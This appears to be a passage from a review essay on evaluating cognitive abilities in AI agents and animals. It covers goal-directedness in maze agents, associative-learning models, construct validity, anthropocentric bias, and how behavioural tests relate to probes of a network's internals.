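An agent that weighs costs should care only about how far it has to walk, but Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance to the cheese still helped to predict the agent's choice after they had accounted for path length. Cheese just behind a wall seems to attract the agent even when the way round is long, which looks more like a pull towards nearby cheese than a weighing of costs. The cheese and corner vectors also worked independently. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector weakened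 the agent's tendency to go to the cheese and strengthened its tendency to go to the corner.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether a mouse in a maze wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Researchers can always describe a goal more finely, so there is always another description to test. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

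Tests can answer some of these questions. The yellow gem test showed that colour mattered more than shape to one agent, and the permeable wall test showed that another agent was not trying to reach the wall. Each test rules out a description of the agent's goal that had fitted all earlier observations, but neither identifies a single true goal.

Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of inputs, rather than a trait it either has or lacks. The same approach suits the maze network, which tends to go to the cheese when it is nearby and to the top right when it is far away. Some of the activations that cause this are known. Saying that the network wants the cheese would also imply that it would stop going to it if the cheese became worthless, which neither the coin nor the maze experiments tested.

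## When do tests and probes justify saying that an agent has an ability?

Saying that an agent has object permanence implies that it will also find hidden food in arenas where it has not been tested. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes such evaluations as measuring performance on a task and then inferring whether the system has the ability. How much evidence this inference needs depends on what an ability is, and researchers disagree about that.

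### Ability as reliable success

Prunty and colleagues compare an ability to an athlete's high jump. An athlete who can jump two metres clears any bar up to that height and fails above it, so we can predict that a three-metre bar will be too high. We could not predict this from the athlete's 85% success rate on past attempts unless we also knew how high the bars had been. On this view, an ability is reliable success across suitable conditions. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues similarly call capabilities dispositions. The Animal-AI tests also fit this view, since *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* presents them as a way to find out whether a system can solve certain kinds of novel problem.

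The best argument for this view is that researchers can hold a jay, a child and a neural network to the same standard without first working out how any of them works. José Hernández-Orallo argues that only general systems need to meet this standard, and that single-task tests suit specialised systems better. *Just aware enough* (2026) objects that many specialised systems also have to cope with change, uncertainty and other agents.

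The main difficulty is deciding which conditions are suitable for testing an ability. Someone who believes the agent has the ability can blame every failure on unsuitable conditions, such as narrow gaps or odd colours, and a sceptic can always ask for a test under one more condition. It helps if researchers name the conditions before they see the results.

A system can also succeed reliably by a method that hardly resembles the ability being tested. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) cites a comparison of simulated walking robots by Raffin and colleagues. A simple oscillator, which moved the legs in a fixed rhythm and ignored the sensors, was competitive with policies trained by reinforcement learning. When the sensors became noisy, the trained policies got much worse, while the oscillator performed as before. A test that measured only success in those conditions would rate the oscillator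 as the better walker, even though it could not detect a hole in the floor.

### Ability as a kind of mechanism

Other researchers consider how an agent succeeds. Bush and colleagues, for example, define planning in a way that requires an agent to form and evaluate plans. Millière and Rathkopf require only a procedure that works in general, no matter how much it differs from the human one.

The best reason to look at an agent's mechanisms is that they determine which tasks it will fail. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 talk. Mitchell's group gave people and three AI models, including OpenAI's o3, puzzles in which they had to work out a rule that turns one coloured grid into another. When people produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about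 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. In one puzzle, o3 stated a rule that did not fit the examples but happened to give the correct grid. People would expect o3 to solve the next puzzle of that kind if they saw only the grid, but not if they read the rule.

It is hard to say which mechanism an ability requires, though, because researchers often don't know how people or animals do the thing in question, and they revise their idea of it as results come in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that when chimpanzees failed some tests of whether they understand what others see, researchers blamed the design of the experiments. They may have been right, but that left unclear which results would have counted as evidence that chimpanzees lack this understanding. Similarly, the Sokoban agent plans by one published definition but may not search by another, and researchers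 can't settle which definition to use by measuring the network further.

### Withholding the word

A more cautious position is that researchers should not describe behaviour in psychological terms as long as simpler learning explains it. Morgan's canon is the best-known version of this position. The simpler explanation is usually associative learning, in which an animal learns to link a stimulus or an action with what follows it.

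People readily see minds everywhere, which is a good reason to be cautious about saying that an agent has a psychological ability. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and almost everyone described it in human terms, with shapes fighting or chasing one another. Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina also advise care with terms such as "awareness" in AI, partly because these terms can suggest that a system deserves moral consideration.

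A determined sceptic can construct an associative explanation for almost any result after the fact. Association lacks the special status that an experiment's design gives a statistical null hypothesis, though some researchers call it the "null hypothesis", as if others had to disprove it first. A common defence is that association is the likelier explanation because it is so widespread among animals. Irina Mikhalevich points out that this defence is circular, because if researchers choose association whenever the evidence supports both explanations equally, it will look more widespread than it is.

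Michael Tomasello and Josep Call argue that the idea that chimpanzees understand something about other minds explains a whole series of experiments, while the sceptic needs a new behavioural rule for each one. This argument is weaker for trained agents, because an agent that has practised three families of tasks for millions of steps may well have learned a separate rule for each. A single explanation gains much more support when the agent also passes kinds of task it never practised.

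### Can association pass the tests?

Lind and Vinken (2021) applied the cautious position in *Can associative learning be the general process for intelligent behavior*. They ran an associative model called A-learning on simulated versions of a selection of tests from research on animal minds. One test, a choice between a smaller and a larger amount of food, was inspired by the Animal-AI competition.

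A-learning stores two kinds of value. One, v(s→b), is the value of doing b on meeting stimulus s. The other, w(s), is the value that the stimulus itself has acquired. After each experience, in which the next stimulus is s′, the model changes both:

Δv(s→b) = α[u(s′) + w(s′) − v(s→b)]

Δw(s) = α[u(s′) + w(s′) − w(s)]

Here u is a built-in value, such as the value of eating, and α is the learning rate, which can differ between the two equations. Suppose food is worth 1, α is 0.1 and all learned values start at 0. The agent goes round a wall, sees food and eats it. The sight of food now has a value of 0.1. The next time the agent does this, the value of going round the wall rises by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Because value spreads backwards from the food, the model can learn a sequence of actions without predicting where the sequence leads.

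This was enough to solve the tests, although one required an added short-term memory. Lind and Vinken conclude that we cannot reject association as a general process behind animal intelligence, provided the animal has suitable senses and movements. *What can associative learning do for planning?* reaches a similar conclusion about apes and crows that seem to plan ahead.

If association is enough to pass a test, passing it is not evidence of any further ability. But the simulation does not show that animals pass the test by association, and it left out much of the problem. In the food test, the model's two options were to take the dish with more food and to take the dish with less, so the designers had already compared the amounts. The result shows that A-learning can come to prefer the larger amount once something else has told the amounts apart, but telling them apart is a large part of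 what a test of numerosity is meant to measure.

In *Discerning Quantity*, Donnelly and Keedwell (2026) tested A-learning in the Animal-AI arena. The agent started on a barrier between two pits, one with one piece of food and the other with two, and could enter only one pit per episode. It sensed the food with nine rays. A hand-coded agent with the same rays and a simple rule for turning towards the larger group got the two pieces every time, so the rays supplied enough information to choose the larger amount.

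A-learning did not reliably choose the larger amount. It tended to repeat whatever had first led to food, even if that was the single piece. With the best of six settings, it learned to collect both pieces in 8 of 10 runs of 1,000 episodes each. Donnelly and Keedwell say this setting made the model explore more, partly because of its high value of β, which controls how the model chooses between actions. But in their formula, an action's probability is proportional to e^(βv), so a higher β makes the model more likely to repeat the actions that have brought the most reward.

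This failure is weak evidence about numerosity. The larger amount was always on the same side within a run, so an agent could have passed by learning to go to that side. An agent that could tell two from one might still have failed because it rarely tried the other pit. Donnelly and Keedwell recognised the problem with the fixed side and placed one piece at random in a later experiment, where A-learning was also unreliable. They also tested PPO, but trained it for only 10,000 steps. It favoured one side, and the favoured side switched when they gave it 15 rays instead of nine.

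The cautious position also suits reinforcement-learning agents poorly, because we already know that reward shaped their networks, whereas it is an open question whether association produced an animal's behaviour. A-learning is itself a form of reinforcement learning. If training by reward were a reason to withhold the word "planning", we would have to withhold it from the Sokoban agent whatever researchers found inside it. It is more sensible to ask whether a simple rule explains what an agent learned than whether a simple process explains how it learned it.

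### Too much credit and too little

Researchers can wrongly credit an agent with an ability because it behaves like an animal that has it. Mitchell illustrates this with pictures of a smiling baby, monkey and robot. The baby is probably happy, but the monkey's expression signals terror and the robot's is a programmed response to a human face.

Even careful experimenters can make this mistake. In a 2007 study that Mitchell describes, infants watched a puppet try to climb a hill while one character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help. In 2012, another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. When they made it bounce after being hindered instead, infants preferred the hinderer. The first group replied that the new puppet show might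 have hidden what the climber was trying to do. In 2024, a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Few claims about trained agents have received comparable scrutiny.

The opposite mistake is to deny an ability when something irrelevant caused the failure. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, a 2025 comment by Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz in Nature Reviews Psychology, gives the example of dogs that failed the invisible displacement task. Researchers first concluded that dogs lack object permanence. Later work found that the container used to move the reward distracted them, and other tests suggest that they have the ability. Similarly, when Mitchell's group showed its puzzles to the models as pictures, a model sometimes stated the intended rule but drew the wrong grid because it had misjudged the grid's size.

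Millière and Rathkopf call this "auxiliary oversight": the researcher overlooks a demand unrelated to the ability. They distinguish it from "mechanistic chauvinism", dismissing a method because people don't use it. Both are forms of anthropocentric bias, the habit of treating human performance or methods as the standard for everyone.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner adds that the standard is often too high even for humans to meet. Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", which combines anthropocentrism with an inflated view of how people think. Giving people the same test corrects for it. Some adults also avoid the harmless trap in the trap-tube task, and children did badly with the hook-shaped block, so neither result should count for much against an agent.

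A test can credit an agent with an ability it lacks or miss one it has. No test can rule out both errors, and a stricter standard for avoiding one allows more of the other. Jonathan Birch, writing about animal welfare, argues that where policy is at stake, the standard of evidence should reflect the harm that each error would do. The same reasoning would justify requiring strong evidence before saying that a delivery robot can remember a pedestrian who has walked behind a van.

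### Does the test measure the same thing in an agent?

Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures the general ability it is meant to measure. A test can be valid for one kind of subject but not another. The displacement task may measure object permanence in toddlers, but in dogs it partly measured distraction. Prunty and colleagues note that human tests are designed for people, who share many basic abilities that the tests don't measure. An AI system may lack any of these abilities.

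An agent's design can change what a test measures, as in tests of delayed gratification. When an animal passes up a small reward now for a larger one later, researchers usually take this as a sign of self-control. Suppose an agent can have food worth 1 at once or food worth 2 after k steps. Ignoring the penalty for each step, a perfectly trained agent should wait if 2γᵏ is greater than 1, where γ is its discount factor. It should wait up to 230 steps if γ = 0.997, but only up to 68 if γ = 0.99. An agent that takes the small reward when the larger one is 100 steps away may therefore do so because its designers set γ to 0.99, not because it lacks self-control.

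An agent's training history also affects what a task measures, for example if the agent has practised a close copy of the task or has never encountered a transparent wall.

Researchers can check a test's validity on subjects whose abilities they already know, as they did with the memoryless agent and O-PIAAGETS. They can also measure the same ability with tasks that share little else, as researchers did with dogs. If an agent finds hidden food both when it has to climb a ramp and when it only has to turn, its success is unlikely to depend on either movement.

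### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz recommend that AI researchers follow comparative psychologists in varying the conditions of a test to find out why a system fails, and in ruling out other explanations before crediting it with an ability. Some of those explanations would never apply to a person. Language models, for example, read numbers in chunks of several digits, and changing how the digits are grouped can greatly improve their arithmetic.

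Mitchell's essay sets out six principles, also published in AI Magazine in 2026. Mitchell advises researchers to watch for their own tendency to see human traits in machines, run controls for other strategies the agent could be using, and vary the test items. Mitchell also advises them to investigate mechanisms, separate competence from performance, and study failures, including experiments that did not work out. Mitchell thinks the field neglects controls in particular, and that its conferences discourage the kind of repeated challenges that the infant study went through.

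Cherep and colleagues define a behavioural test formally. Let M be an agent's score and φ a property that we care about, such as whether it follows the food. The score fails to identify the property if two agents, A and B, can have the same M but different φ. A behavioural test is an additional measure, T, chosen so that

φ(A) ≠ φ(B) implies T(A) ≠ T(B).

In the invented example of the tracking agent and the wall-searching agent, T could be the score when the food always rolls behind a narrower wall.

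The converse does not hold. Two agents that both follow the food can get different results on T, perhaps because one steers badly, so researchers still need control conditions to show that a difference in T comes from the property they care about. A recording of everything an agent does would also satisfy the definition for any property of its behaviour, without showing what the agent can do. Cherep and colleagues accept that failing to detect an ability does not prove its absence. They regard behavioural tests and studies of a network's internals as complementary, with the tests finding a pattern and the internal studies explaining what produces it.

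Errors can be more informative than successes. Alex Taylor and colleagues recommend looking for "signatures", the characteristic mistakes, limits and biases of a way of thinking (described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach, giving 50 language models 258 experiments that people had also taken. On text experiments, the best model accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers, against a ceiling of 93% set by how consistent the human answers were. This score measures resemblance to people rather than ability, so a model that reasoned better than people would also fall short of the ceiling.

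### When the test and the probe disagree

Suppose we test whether an agent can find hidden food and train a probe to predict the food's position while the food is out of sight. The agent can reliably reach food that stays in view, and the probe has passed the usual checks against shuffled labels and an untrained network.

| Hidden-food test | Position decodable? | What we may conclude | What could still be wrong |
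|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Yes | The agent probably keeps track of the food | It may use a shortcut and leave the information unused |
| Passed | No | The agent succeeds by unknown means | The probe may have missed the information |
| Failed | Yes | The agent probably retains the position but does not act on it here | The probe may be reading something correlated, such as the agent's heading |
| Failed | No | The agent probably does not keep track of the food in these conditions | The probe may have missed the information, or the agent may succeed in other conditions |

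When an agent passes the test and a probe can decode the hidden object's position, intervening on that representation can test whether the agent uses it to pass. The evidence for the Sokoban agent comes closest to this standard, but it concerns planning rather than hidden objects.

People who define ability differently disagree most about an agent when its test and probe results conflict. One example is the agent that turns to face the food as it disappears and then rolls straight ahead. It passes the test, but its memory may contain nothing about the food. Someone who defines ability as reliable success should credit the agent with the ability in any arena where this works, while someone who requires an internal record of the food should not do so without one. Turning the agent at random before it can move would show whether it still succeeds when it isn't already facing the food. The two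 people might then agree on what to expect from the agent, even if they still disagreed about whether to call it an ability.

An agent may fail a test of object permanence even though a probe can find the hidden food's position in its activations. Until some behaviour of the agent depends on that information, it is safer to say that its activations contain the position than that it has object permanence. The agent resembles a young infant who looks longer at an impossible event but does not search for a hidden toy. Many psychologists credit the infant with some grasp of hidden objects, but their evidence is the infant's own behaviour, whereas a researcher's probe extracts the position from the agent.

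Dreamer 1 often reached the food in the grid task when it was visible but rarely when it was hidden. The agent belongs in one of the bottom two rows, but we cannot tell which from its behaviour alone. If a probe found the food's position in the agent's memory, more training on how to search might fix the failure. If a well-checked probe found nothing, the agent would first have to learn to remember the position.
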